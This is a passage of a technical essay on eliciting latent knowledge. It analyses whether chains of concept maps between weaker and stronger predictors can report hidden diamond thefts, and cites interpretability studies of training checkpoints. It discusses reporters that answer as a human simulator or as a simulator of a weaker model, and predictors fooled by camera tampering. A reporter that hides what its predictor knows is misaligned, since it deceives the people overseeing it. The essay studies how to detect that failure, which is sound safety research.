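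Limiting the map to linear functions isn't enough to separate translation from simulation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's state, one that distinguishes between the inputs and one that steers the output. Copying a value along the combined direction then changes the output as if the network itself had connected the two.

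They demonstrated this with a rule that English doesn't have, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A rotation extended with a free linear map on just two dimensions made a one-billion-parameter model appear to follow the rule. They also found such a map for carrying a one in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing its two dimensions from the model's state lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.1%.

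In M₂, one direction might record whether a plan sends the guard away, and another might steer the forecast towards an empty pedestal. Together, they could be mistaken for a diamond variable. Engineers can try to prevent this mistake by deleting the directions and checking that M₂ gets worse at forecasting thefts. The check can mislead, because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that passing intervention tests is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be faithful.

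Even a perfect interchange score does not solve the main problem. If M₁ understands all the test videos, M₁ and M₂ change their forecasts in the same way, and the weak-model simulator's diamond variable can match too.

### Testing the map on deceptions

The most direct test is to use inputs that fool M₁. The experiment with looped recordings in a simulated vault is the simplest version. Engineers could extend it to compare all the penalties above:

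1. **Freeze M₁ and collect deceptions.** As in that experiment, keep only the thefts that M₂'s probe detects and M₁'s misses.
2. **Sort them by method.** Put looped recordings in one family, replicas in another, hacked cameras in another, and so on. Keep all of them out of the map's training data.
3. **Train many maps.** Vary the penalties, the value of λ and the size of the map. Use some of the families to choose among them.
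4. **Score the chosen map once on the remaining families.** Count false alarms too, on similar videos in which the diamond is safe.

A machine target makes this much easier because a trick that fools a frozen M₁ will fool it every time, whereas people remember a trick after someone explains it. Engineers can also use M₁'s gradients, which show how each part of a plan affects its diamond variable, to search for thefts that it misses. Some of these will exploit quirks of M₁, such as its response to a meaningless pattern of pixels, so they should form a separate family. Existing benchmarks on tampered measurements test detectors in a similar way.

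The sorting matters because a map could learn to recognise a trick without learning to translate. If looped recordings appear in both the validation and the test families, engineers may choose the map that best detects loops. The number of families also limits what the test can show, however many videos each contains. If a map passes on all of ten randomly chosen families, we can be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than 26% of similar families. With thirty families, the figure falls to about 10%.

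To find the cause of a failure, engineers can write "gone" into M₁'s diamond variable by hand. If the base reporter doesn't then answer "gone", the fault lies in M₁ or the reporter. If it does, the map has lost information that the probe found in M₂. Engineers can then check whether the map's output matches M₁'s own state on the same video. A close match would mean that the map simulates M₁.

A pass would show that the map is not just a weak-model simulator and can convey facts that M₁ misses, even for kinds of deception absent from its training. It would also show which penalties help in practice, which nobody can determine from ARC's counterexamples alone. Christiano and colleagues would also use several reporters with different penalties, treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. This should catch more thefts but also reject more good plans. If each of twenty reporters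 wrongly rejects 1% of good plans, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 18%.

A map that uses a model slightly better than M₁ would also pass if the staged thefts were simple enough, so a pass would not show that the map reports all the information in M₂. To check for this, engineers could train several predictors with capabilities between those of M₁ and M₂, then grade each theft by how capable a predictor has to be to detect it. If the map's score drops sharply on thefts that only M₂ detects, it is probably simulating one of the intermediate predictors. This grading covers only thefts that M₂ can detect and that people can stage.

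## Linking the maps into a chain of stronger predictors

A map that passes these tests connects only two predictors. If the strongest predictor is far more capable than M₁, engineers need a series of maps, and an error rate that is acceptable for a single map may be too high for a series of twenty.

### Building the chain from the bottom

Engineers would build a chain of n predictors in this order:

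1. Train M₁ to Mₙ on the same kinds of videos and plans, making each larger than the one before by the same factor.
2. Test M₁'s concepts and train the base reporter.
3. Train c₂, the map from M₂ to M₁, and test it on thefts that M₂ detects and M₁ misses.
4. Once c₂ passes, do the same for c₃, and continue up to cₙ.
5. After adding each map, test the whole chain on thefts that only its top predictor detects.

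Starting at the bottom of the chain lets engineers find faults while the models are small and people can still follow most of the thefts. Step 5 tests the composition claim. If c₂ does badly on the states that c₃ produces, engineers can retrain c₂ on those states, using M₁'s states on the same videos as targets. This trains c₂ to handle c₃'s small inaccuracies, but the targets still contain M₁'s mistakes about hidden thefts.

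To check a new plan, the engineers run only the top predictor:

```
z = state of M_n after it processes the plan
for k = n down to 2:
    z = c_k(z)
answer = the base reporter's answer from z
```

### A sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes in ARC's contest for a different design, and Mini and Bousfield later wrote a follow-up. This design uses the same series of predictors but gives each one its own reporter, which answers people's questions directly. Engineers train R₁ for M₁, adapt it into R₂ for M₂, and so on. They penalise the complexity of each change, and not the complexity of the reporter that results. If the reporters share an architecture and Rₖ has weights θₖ, the loss could be

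L(θₖ₊₁) = error on people's answers + λ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

The Alignment Research Center hopes this will work because direct translation may be the simplest way to answer questions about a simple predictor, which gives R₁ a good chance of being honest. Turning an honest reporter into a human simulator always adds at least a fixed amount of complexity. Updating the honest reporter for a slightly stronger predictor adds less complexity the closer the two predictors are. If the steps are small enough, the honest update always adds less complexity than the switch to a human simulator.

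The invented figures from the case for short steps show how this could work. A human simulator has a complexity of 100 units, and a direct translator has a complexity of 20 units for M₁ and 500 for Mₙ. If the translator grows evenly, each step adds 24 units in a chain of twenty steps, or 80 units in a chain of six. Both increases are smaller than the 100 units needed to switch to simulation, so the penalty favours honesty. With only three steps, each adds 160 units, and the penalty favours the switch.

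The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers have a similar hope for ordinary training. They expect a system that is honest early on to stay honest, because it needs only small updates to do so but would need a larger one to become dishonest.

However, the difficulty of switching may not stay fixed. If a reporter can reuse a strong predictor's own model of people, and this reduces the difficulty from 100 units to 10, even twenty steps are too few. The honest update can also suddenly become difficult if the predictor acquires a new way of predicting from one step to the next.

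| | Chain of maps | Sequence of reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets | Activations of the next weaker predictor | People's answers |
| Likely counterfeit | Simulator of the next weaker predictor | Simulator of a person |
| Concepts an answer has to pass through | Those of every weaker predictor | Only those in people's questions |
| Repairing a fault near the bottom | Replace one map and retest | Retrain every later reporter |

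The sequence of reporters avoids the main weakness of the chain of maps, because Rₙ reads Mₙ's state directly and no weaker predictor can limit what it reports. However, it lacks the chain's extra training data. People can label one set of videos and reuse the labels for every reporter, but these are still the easy videos, in which a translator and a simulator agree.

Engineers could also combine the designs by building Rₖ₊₁ from Rₖ and a small adapter placed in front of it, which converts Mₖ₊₁'s state into a form Rₖ can read. The adapter is a concept map, and they could train it on both Mₖ's activations and people's answers. Where the two kinds of target differ about the diamond, people could watch the video again.

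### How long each step should be

If Mₙ is a million times the size of M₁, the chain can span the gap in twenty doublings or six tenfold increases. If training compute is proportional to size and each predictor is s times as large as the one below it, training all the weaker predictors takes about 1/(s − 1) times as much compute as training the strongest. The table uses an assumed error rate of 1% for each map.

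| Size relative to the predictor below | Maps | Extra training cost | Answers that survive if errors are independent | Answers that survive in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 | 100% | 82% | 80% |
| 4 times | 10 | 33% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 times | 6 | 11% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 times | 3 | 1% | 97% | 97% |

If each map preserves 99% of answers and the errors are independent, a chain of n maps preserves a share of 0.99ⁿ. In the worst case, no two maps fail on the same input, so the error rates add up. In the best case, all the maps fail on the same inputs, so the chain preserves 99% of answers however many maps it has.

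That last case could be the most dangerous, even though it sounds the best. If 1% of videos hide a theft and every map fails on exactly those videos, the chain answers 99% of questions correctly and misses every hidden theft. Engineers should therefore calculate separately how often "gone" survives the whole chain in hidden thefts. If each map preserves it in 90% of them and the failures are independent, it survives twenty maps in 12% of hidden thefts and six maps in 53%. For it to survive the whole chain in 90%, each map would have to preserve it in 99.5% of hidden thefts with twenty maps, or 98.3% with six.

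The table makes long steps look better than they are, because a map across a tenfold gap is probably less accurate than a map across a doubling. A chain of twenty doublings is as accurate as a chain of six tenfold steps if the error is 1% per doubling and 3.3% per tenfold step. If the error per tenfold step is higher than that, the twenty doublings preserve more answers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) finds a similar trade-off when weaker AIs oversee stronger ones in stages. The probabilities of success multiply, and either many steps or a single step may be best, depending on the conditions.

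Small errors in the activations can also grow on the way down. Suppose each map adds an error of at most ε and stretches any error in its input by at most a factor of L. After n maps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

For twenty maps, this is about 9ε if L is 0.9, 20ε if L is 1, and 57ε if L is 1.1. Engineers can measure L for each map by slightly changing its input, and penalise maps that amplify errors. But too strong a penalty would also shrink the difference between "present" and "gone".

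### When one map simulates

If cₖ, the map from Mₖ to Mₖ₋₁, is a weak-model simulator, the maps below it receive the same input they would if Mₖ₋₁ were the top of the chain. The chain then loses all information found only in Mₖ and the stronger predictors, except what appears in the predicted video.

In the following example with five predictors, each one detects a trick that fools all the weaker ones.

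| Trick | Weakest predictor that detects it | Every map faithful | c₄ simulates M₃ | c₂ simulates M₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph over the lens | M₁ | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Looped recording | M₂ | Reported | Reported | Missed |
| Hacked camera software | M₃ | Reported | Reported | Missed |
| Replica diamond | M₄ | Reported | Missed | Missed |
| Attack on the transistors | M₅ | Reported | Missed | Missed |

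If several maps simulate, the lowest of them limits what the chain can report. When c₂ simulates M₁, the three maps above it make no difference, even if they are all faithful. If every map simulates, the chain reports what M₁ would conclude. If the base reporter also simulates a person, the chain reports what that person would conclude from watching a video of M₅'s forecast. The person would still notice any theft visible in that forecast, which is better than one M₁ could make.

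A chain of twenty maps is more likely to include an unfaithful one than a chain of six. If each map independently had a 95% chance of being faithful, all twenty would be faithful with a probability of 36%, and all six with a probability of 74%. The maps probably wouldn't be independent, though, because engineers would train them all by the same method. If that method produced one simulator, it might produce simulators at all twenty steps, but a method that reliably produced faithful maps would work for the whole chain.

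The kinds of theft the chain misses help locate the fault. If the chain reports hacked software but misses replicas, the engineers should examine c₄ first. They could also train a map directly from M₅ to M₃ and compare its output with that of c₅ followed by c₄. If one route gives "gone" and the other "present", at least one map is wrong. Agreement is less conclusive, because both routes might simulate M₃.

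### "Gone for reasons unknown"

A faithful chain cannot carry a full account of the transistor attack down to M₁. M₅ may represent how a pattern of memory accesses changes stored values, how this makes the camera show an old picture, and how a thief then takes the diamond. M₄ has no variable for the relevant property of the transistors, so c₅ can convey only that something has altered the camera's memory. Further down the chain, the state may represent only that the picture is false. At M₁, it may represent only that the diamond is gone for unknown reasons, which is enough for the owner to reject the plan.

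To carry even this short message, every predictor in the chain needs a diamond variable that can differ from the picture and a way to represent a loss without a cause. If diamonds in M₃'s training videos disappear only when a visible thief takes them, M₃ may have no state for a diamond that is gone although nobody entered the vault, and c₄ would then have nothing suitable to output. Even if M₃ has such a state, c₃ may treat it as a slightly damaged version of an ordinary state and "repair" it by putting the diamond back.

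Engineers could prepare the predictors by including unexplained losses in the training data. For example, one camera might show a diamond in its case all night, but in the morning a guard opens the case in front of a second camera and finds it empty. Nothing in the video explains the loss, so a predictor that has processed the whole video should represent the diamond as gone and the first camera's picture as false, without representing a cause.

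These videos would be especially useful for training the maps. Once the guard has found the empty case, even M₁'s state represents that the diamond is gone, so that state is a correct target. The videos would give the maps examples of the information they need to translate, but only from cases in which both predictors represent the outcome. Engineers would still have to test whether the maps translate this information correctly when only the stronger predictor represents it.

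### Model sizes or saved checkpoints

The rungs could be separate models of increasing size, as in experiments that bootstrap supervision through intermediate models. They could also be checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved during training. Separate models can cover a very wide range, and the small ones take little computation to run. But each has its own arrangement of variables, so every map has to learn a new correspondence.

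Saving checkpoints adds almost no computation to training, but each checkpoint is as large as the finished model and takes as much computation to run. Checkpoints also cover a narrower range than models of different sizes. Each Pythia language model has 154 published checkpoints, up to training step 143,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) found that these models spend roughly the first 1,000 steps learning how often words and pairs of words occur, and that most of their later features start to form only after that. Steps 1,000 to 143,000 span just over seven doublings, so a millionfold chain would have to combine checkpoints with models of different sizes.

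Checkpoints of one network do have an advantage for training the maps, because their activations have the same layout. The map between neighbouring checkpoints can start as the identity, which passes every activation through unchanged, and engineers can penalise it for moving away:

L(C) = average of ‖Cz₂ − z₁‖² + λ‖C − I‖²

Here C is the matrix of a linear map and I is the identity matrix. In the earlier numerical example, ridge regression discarded M₂'s activation for hidden thefts because it was 0 in every training video. The new penalty pulls unused weights towards the identity instead, so the map would pass the activation down unchanged.

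This works only down to the checkpoint where the concept first formed. In earlier checkpoints, the same activation means something else or nothing, so a map has to convert "hidden theft" into "the diamond is gone". Most of the difficulty is then in one map, and the engineers need to know which one.

### Following a concept from its first appearance

One proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, is to interpret a predictor while it trains and track every concept from the moment it appears. The proposal compares concepts to names. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and speakers have passed the name on ever since. Someone who studied only how people use the word today would find it harder to work out what it refers to.

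Under this proposal, engineers train a reporter on the judgments of experts who interpret neural networks. For each part of the predictor, the reporter receives the part's current state, its earlier states and their interpretations, and the training data just used or about to be used. If the next batch of data teaches the predictor to recognise cats, the reporter can predict that a cat circuit will form. In the vault, engineers could hold back all videos of looped recordings until a chosen step and then watch which variables change. This is meant to let people understand the predictor completely while it is simple and keep up with it as it grows. A sudden reorganisation of the predictor's concepts could break the chain of interpretations, and engineers can only hope that any reorganisation will leave some concepts intact.

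To follow a concept, researchers first need to recognise it in each checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns against training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and matching the features afterwards, because even two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features. A crosscoder needs no matching because it uses one set of features for all the checkpoints. The length of a feature's direction in each checkpoint shows how strongly the feature is present at that point in training.

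Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Around step 1,000, their directions became nearly perpendicular to what they had been, but after that they turned gradually. This supports starting the maps from the identity, but only after step 1,000.

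More complex features tended to appear later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 features for complexity, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature was strongest. Features that respond to the previous word appeared at around training steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Some features formed gradually and others abruptly. Adding checkpoints makes gradual features change less from one checkpoint to the next, but an abrupt feature may still be missing from one checkpoint and fully formed in the next.

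In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched features across separate autoencoders, so some of the births and deaths they report may be failed matches. They used seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and found that the rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold in the first 1% of training. About 50 long-lived features in each model accounted for much of its behavior. By step 1,000, 73% of these features were present in the 160-million-parameter model and 59% in the 410-million-parameter one.

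What these features respond to stopped changing early in training, but their directions kept changing for much longer. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 into the finished 160-million-parameter model, its prediction loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features altogether (0.90). So a probe from an early checkpoint could fail on the finished model even if the concept is the same, and a concept map would have to correct for the change in direction. The shift was larger than the work of Ge and colleagues suggests, which is a reason to measure it before relying on the identity map.

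The long-lived features also differ from those the vault needs, since many respond to parts of words or to the structure of a text. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature only if it was active on at least 0.5% of their samples, and sophisticated tampering should be much rarer than that. They also ranked features by how much their activity varied. In the smaller model, 43% of the top quarter of features present at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. A narrow concept of one kind of tampering may therefore be among the hardest to follow.

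Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found that concepts can also lose importance and regain it. They compared checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of text, and measured how much each feature helped the model match verbs with their subjects. For a feature that detects the singular noun "woman", 55% of the total effect came at the first checkpoint, 10% at the second and 34% at the third. A feature for "man" fell to 1% at the second checkpoint and recovered to 46% at the third. A feature with little effect on one task may still be present, but engineers should check the diamond variable at every rung, not only the first and last.

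Bayazit and colleagues' results also give some support for short steps. When they replaced a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss mostly rose by less than 0.2, but it rose by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. A crosscoder for two checkpoints took about six hours on one graphics processor, so twenty neighbouring pairs of models this small would take only about 120 hours.

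Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues tested maps between checkpoints more directly in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026). They split the activations of seven language models at eight checkpoints into components, and learned a map from the components of earlier checkpoints to those of the final one. They then rebuilt the final model's activations from the mapped components and ran the rest of the model on them. The median loss of accuracy was 2.68 percentage points, compared with 0.37 to 0.80 points when the components came from the same checkpoint.

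This is encouraging for neighbouring rungs, but the rebuilt activations were about as far from the real ones as using the average activation every time would have been, so the models may not have depended much on the activations that Bernas and colleagues replaced. Their maps also ran from earlier checkpoints to the final one, whereas a chain runs the other way and has to preserve facts that the earlier checkpoint would have missed.

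Engineers can use such measurements to decide where to place the checkpoints. If they start at step 1,000 and double the step number each time, about half the checkpoints fall in the first 10,000 steps of a run like Pythia's, when features change fastest. They would need more checkpoints around the point where videos of a new kind of tampering enter the training data, because the map across that point has to translate the concept of that tampering into older concepts.

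## Objections to the chain: new ways of predicting and missing information

The case for short steps assumes that neighbouring predictors work in much the same way. If a predictor learns a way of forecasting that has nothing in common with its old one, the gap between two neighbours may stay just as wide however many predictors engineers add to the chain.

### A second way of predicting

The Alignment Research Center calls each way of predicting a mode, and it considers new modes the main problem with training a sequence of reporters. In the Game of Life, one mode tracks cells and another tracks gliders, and there may be no obvious halfway stage between them. A predictor can still move smoothly from one mode to the other by computing a forecast in each and gradually shifting the weights in their average.

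Suppose the old mode gives a 90% chance that the camera will show the diamond tomorrow, and a new mode with a weight of 5% gives a 50% chance. The combined forecast is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%

The forecast has changed by only two percentage points, but the predictor now contains a second model of the vault. An honest reporter needs a direct translator for each model, and the second translator is equally complex whether the new model has a weight of 5% or 95%.

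The table continues the earlier invented example, in which the translator for the old mode grows by 480 units over the whole chain and a human simulator has a complexity of 100. A translator for the new mode is assumed to have a complexity of 300.

| Steps in the chain | Growth of the old translator per step | Translator for the new mode | Human simulator for the new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 300 | 100 |
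| 20 | 24 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 300 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 300 | 100 |

With more steps in the chain, the old translator grows less at each step, but the translator for the new way of predicting still has to be added in a single step.

Suppose also that reading the new mode improves the reporter's training score by the equivalent of 25 units for each percentage point of the mode's weight. At a weight of 3%, the gain is 75 units, which is too small for training to add either the simulator or the translator. At 5%, the gain is 125 units, which is enough to add the simulator but not the translator. At 12%, the gain would be enough to add the translator, but the simulator is already in place and gives the same answers on the training videos, so replacing it would not improve the score. Even if the weight rose by only 0.1 percentage points at a time, training would still add the simulator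 just after 4%.

The damage is slight at first because the old mode dominates. Suppose both modes detect a theft that a person would miss, and the reporter gives the modes' answers the same weights as the predictor does. When the new mode's weight is 5%, the reporter still answers "gone". Once that weight passes 50%, the answer changes to "present", so the reporter misses a theft it used to detect, even though the predictor has improved.

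In a chain of maps, a new mode of prediction causes difficulty at the link where it first appears. Suppose M₈ is the first predictor with the new mode. The maps above it can pass the new mode's state down almost unchanged, because the predictors on both sides have that mode. M₇ has only the old mode, so c₈ has to translate. But M₈'s old mode is nearly a copy of M₇, and shorter steps between predictors make the copy even closer. A map that passes on this copy and ignores the new mode is very simple and matches M₇'s activations almost perfectly. It acts as a weak-model simulator, so the chain loses any information that only the new mode computes.

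A longer step might therefore work better at this point. If engineers linked M₇ directly to a predictor that had dropped the old mode, the map would have no copy to pass on. It would have to translate the new mode or reproduce M₇'s calculations, and translation could well be simpler. But the engineers would first have to notice that the predictor had changed modes.

The reader who proposed the chain of maps foresaw a similar failure, in which several predictors gain almost nothing from extra capacity and the next one suddenly uses it. Another reader suggested delaying the new way of predicting through gradient starvation, which occurs when a network already fits its data so well that training teaches it little else. But a predictor held back this way would probably forecast worse than one trained without the restriction.

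### Whether the modes stay linked

A predictor with two modes may need to translate between them to make its predictions. For example, it might simulate most of a Game of Life board in terms of gliders and one important region in terms of cells, converting gliders into cells whenever they enter that region. A reporter that could already read one mode would then need only a small update to read the other, because it could use this conversion.

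The Alignment Research Center replies that its counterexample concerns cases where translation is more complex than either mode. Suppose each mode has a complexity of 200 units and a translator between them has 300. Adding those 300 units to the new mode instead could make it two and a half times as large. If that improves the forecasts more than a translator would, training will expand the new mode until it does everything the old one did, and the predictor will never need the translator.

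This reply is enough for a worst-case argument, but it depends on an extra assumption about which use of the 300 units improves forecasts more. Experiments on small networks give some idea of how modes develop in practice.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found something very like the averaging of modes. They trained a two-layer network on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of tables, which gave the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. The network could recall the tables from training or estimate a new one from the current sequence. In either case, it could use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. A weighted average of the predictions from these four methods matched the network's own almost exactly.

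The weights shifted during training, sometimes while the error on familiar tables fell smoothly. In one run, a new method barely changed performance on familiar tables but had a much larger effect on unfamiliar ones. In the vault, a new method could likewise appear without any visible change on ordinary videos and matter only in unusual cases. Network size also affected which method the network used. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many tables in its training data before it estimated new tables from pairs, so rungs of different sizes may predict in different ways even if engineers train them on the same videos. The weighted average describes the network's outputs and doesn't prove that the network performs four separate calculations. However, Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training tables from the network's neurons during the periods when it relied on recall.

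Other evidence supports the idea that modes stay linked. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer network to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. At first, the network mostly copied the label of the matching example. Later, it had memorised which label belonged to the character, but still needed to find that label in the examples. The two strategies coexisted for a long time, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

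The switch happened almost entirely in the first layer. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, those versions behaved as before, except those from an initial flat period. The two strategies competed to determine the output but shared many components. The first strategy emerged quickly only because the second was slowly developing those shared components.

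The new translator could be simpler if the two modes share machinery. In the invented example, the existing translator would have to cover more than two-thirds of the new mode to reduce the addition from 300 units to less than the simulator's 100. Substantial sharing is possible, as in Singh and colleagues' network, but that network's two strategies are far more alike than a model of cells and a model of gliders.

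Stecher and colleagues found signs of continuity in language models. By the end of training, 64% of the active features in the smaller of their two models, and 53% in the larger, connected to the long-lived features through chains of overlapping activity. This suggests that later features mostly develop around earlier ones rather than forming a separate system. But an overlap shows only that features respond to some of the same text. Two unrelated models of the vault would also overlap, because both would respond to the diamond.

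### Abrupt and gradual learning

The objection also depends on whether concepts appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that average loss falls smoothly while individual capabilities can shift in phases, which makes it hard to forecast what a model will learn next. It also cautions that a model's behaviour and its internal workings need not change at the same time, or equally abruptly.

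*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts in Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each size with different random starting weights. In one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied widely between versions of the same size. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten versions learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

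In a chain of separately trained models, this randomness could leave M₄ without a concept that M₃ has, even though M₄ is larger. M₄ then could not pass that concept down from M₅ to M₃. A chain made of saved checkpoints from one network avoids this problem.

The sudden improvement had a fairly compact cause. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint achieved most of the later one's performance. An abrupt change in behaviour may therefore require only a small update to a translator, and the discrete-modes objection applies only if a change is both sudden and complex.

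The researchers also trained a one-layer network to compute 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. Its loss fell in steps, each occurring when the network learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

Such discoveries may be less sudden inside the network than they look from outside. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that in a small task, attention moved gradually towards the right inputs before the loss suddenly dropped. Engineers who monitored only the forecasts would miss this progress. A checkpoint saved before the drop could serve as an intermediate model in the chain.

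Studies of individual features show both patterns. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) found that features in several subject areas appear at clear thresholds of training time and model size. Ge and colleagues found features that formed gradually, features that formed abruptly, and some that were present in the random network before training, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Bayazit and colleagues saw features change from detecting particular words to detecting abstract grammatical groups even after accuracy had stopped improving. Two rungs can therefore predict equally well and still need substantial translation between them.

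None of these experiments measures how complex a translator would have to be, which is what decides the argument. Researchers could estimate this using checkpoints 16,000, 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 steps apart. At each distance, they would find the simplest change to a map that keeps it passing tests on staged deceptions. If the required change shrinks towards zero with the distance, short steps work. If it levels off above zero around some point in training, the predictor has probably acquired a new mode there. So far, the evidence for sudden changes in narrow skills is much stronger than the evidence for the sudden arrival of a whole new model of the world.

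### Whether a finite set of labels could settle everything

A different objection concerns where the information in the chain's answers comes from. One response to ARC's 2021 report, posted on the Alignment Forum, argues that any method with two modest guarantees would have an implausible consequence. It makes these assumptions:

1. A question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" has a definite answer in every case under consideration.
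2. People can answer an easy set of cases perfectly, and can recognise which cases belong to it.
3. Given answers from the easy set, the method finds a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
4. That reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
5. Whatever the easy set, short of all the cases, engineers can find a predictor whose internal state makes such a reporter possible.

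The new "yes" answers must be correct, so engineers can add them to the easy set and repeat the process with a new predictor. The process can reach a fixed point, where another round changes nothing, only when the easy set contains every case. A finite number of human answers would then have settled the question for all of them.

The response argues that this is unlikely because people extend their concepts according to what they value. For example, a surgical plan might turn a dog into its mirror image, down to its molecules. The dog would look healthy but starve, because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. To report that the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond, a reporter needs information about what people want from each, and labels on easy cases contain little of it. The response presents this as a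 sign that no method can meet both guarantees, but doesn't prove it.

One reader pointed out that the process might improve forever without covering every case. Suppose the task is to recognise Hungarian essays about astrology, and the easy set contains only simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. A reporter could handle slightly longer texts by deleting one blank space from the end. The next could delete two, and so on. Every round adds new cases, but the limit of this process is a reporter that ignores trailing blanks and still can't judge a difficult essay. The respondent agreed that each round might have to be guaranteed to solve a fixed share of the remaining cases. If that share were 10%, 44 rounds would solve 99% of them, but this is a far stronger guarantee than one new case per round.

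Other readers rejected the fifth assumption, arguing that a method might extend people's answers to some harder cases and then stop because no available predictor supports another extension. They also noted that the set of cases seems to grow during the argument. It starts with cases that have a definite answer, but the question of whether a mirror-image dog is "healthy" may not have one. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and an AI could choose plans that avoid them.

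Errors make endless repetition even less plausible. In one reader's example, a vault has 20 switches and 1,048,576 possible settings, half of them safe. If the process adds the safe settings one at a time, and one new answer in 1,024 is wrong, it accumulates about 512 mistakes, each of which becomes training data for later rounds. Several readers added that repetition can't create information, so any answer the process reaches must already follow from the original labels, the sensor data and the assumptions built into the method. The writer replied that the rounds could be steps in working out what the original evidence implies, and that nobody knows how much it implies.

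These replies weaken the argument considerably, but the chain is most exposed to it if engineers use each reporter's answers as labels for the next. The sequence of reporters already has to extend people's answers from easy videos to hard ones. With this labeling, engineers would also be running the repeated process, and mistakes would carry over from one reporter to the next.

A chain of maps doesn't have to produce the missing information from people's labels. The labels identify the diamond variable in M₁, while the knowledge that a thief has taken the diamond comes from the strongest predictor, which learned it from a large number of videos. The maps do have to extend M₁'s concepts to situations M₁ never encountered, and in a case like the mirror-image dog, training could extend a concept in a way that has nothing to do with what people value. Restricting the chain to plain questions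 avoids most of this problem, provided someone can tell which questions are still plain.

### Learning from better and better judges

Another group of contest entries would train a model on the verdicts of increasingly careful human judges, H(1) to H(N). H(1) might watch the video once, while H(20) might investigate for 20 days with a team of scientists. If enough investigation eventually leads to the right answer, the model might extrapolate to that answer from the first 20 judges' verdicts.

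The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may learn to simulate some later judge, such as H(50), instead of translating the predictor's state. If simulation is simpler and faster, nothing in training would favor translation. H(50) could still miss an attack on the transistors.

Engineers could label every example with the judge's number. A model that always answered as H(50) would then do badly on H(3)'s examples, because it wouldn't reproduce H(3)'s mistakes. The model would have to learn how verdicts depend on the number, and the engineers could ask for the verdict of judge 1,000,000. But the simplest way to fit the data may be to model how people produced it. Nobody investigates for a million days, so the most likely explanation for that number is an accident, such as a typing error. The model would then predict the verdict recorded after such an accident, rather than the one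 a million days of science would lead to.

This objection applies only partly when the judges are predictors. Each concept map learns from one judge, the next weaker predictor, and doesn't have to extrapolate along the series. If the training data still contains that predictor's mistakes, a map that simulates a better predictor fits the data worse because it doesn't copy them. Once engineers remove the mistakes, a map can fit the data equally well by simulating the weaker predictor, simulating a somewhat better one, or translating faithfully, so it could again learn to simulate a better predictor instead of translating faithfully.

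Engineers could also follow the contest entries more closely by training one reporter on the verdicts of M₁ to Mₙ₋₁. Unlike human judges, the predictors can process every video, and engineers can test the extrapolation by leaving Mₙ₋₁ out of training and comparing the reporter's prediction with Mₙ₋₁'s verdict. But a human judge can state a verdict, while M₅'s verdict on the diamond is in its internal state, so engineers would already need a faithful translation from M₅ to use it as a label.

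Comparing the predictors only on forecasts, such as whether a guard who opens the vault next week will find the diamond, would avoid the need for translation, because every predictor can make this forecast as a video. However, the series would then converge on the best forecast of what the guard finds. If the diamond had been replaced with a replica good enough to fool the guard, even a perfect forecast would show the guard finding a diamond, and the fact that it is a replica would appear only in the predictor's internal state.

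## Experiments on strong models trained from weak or fallible labels

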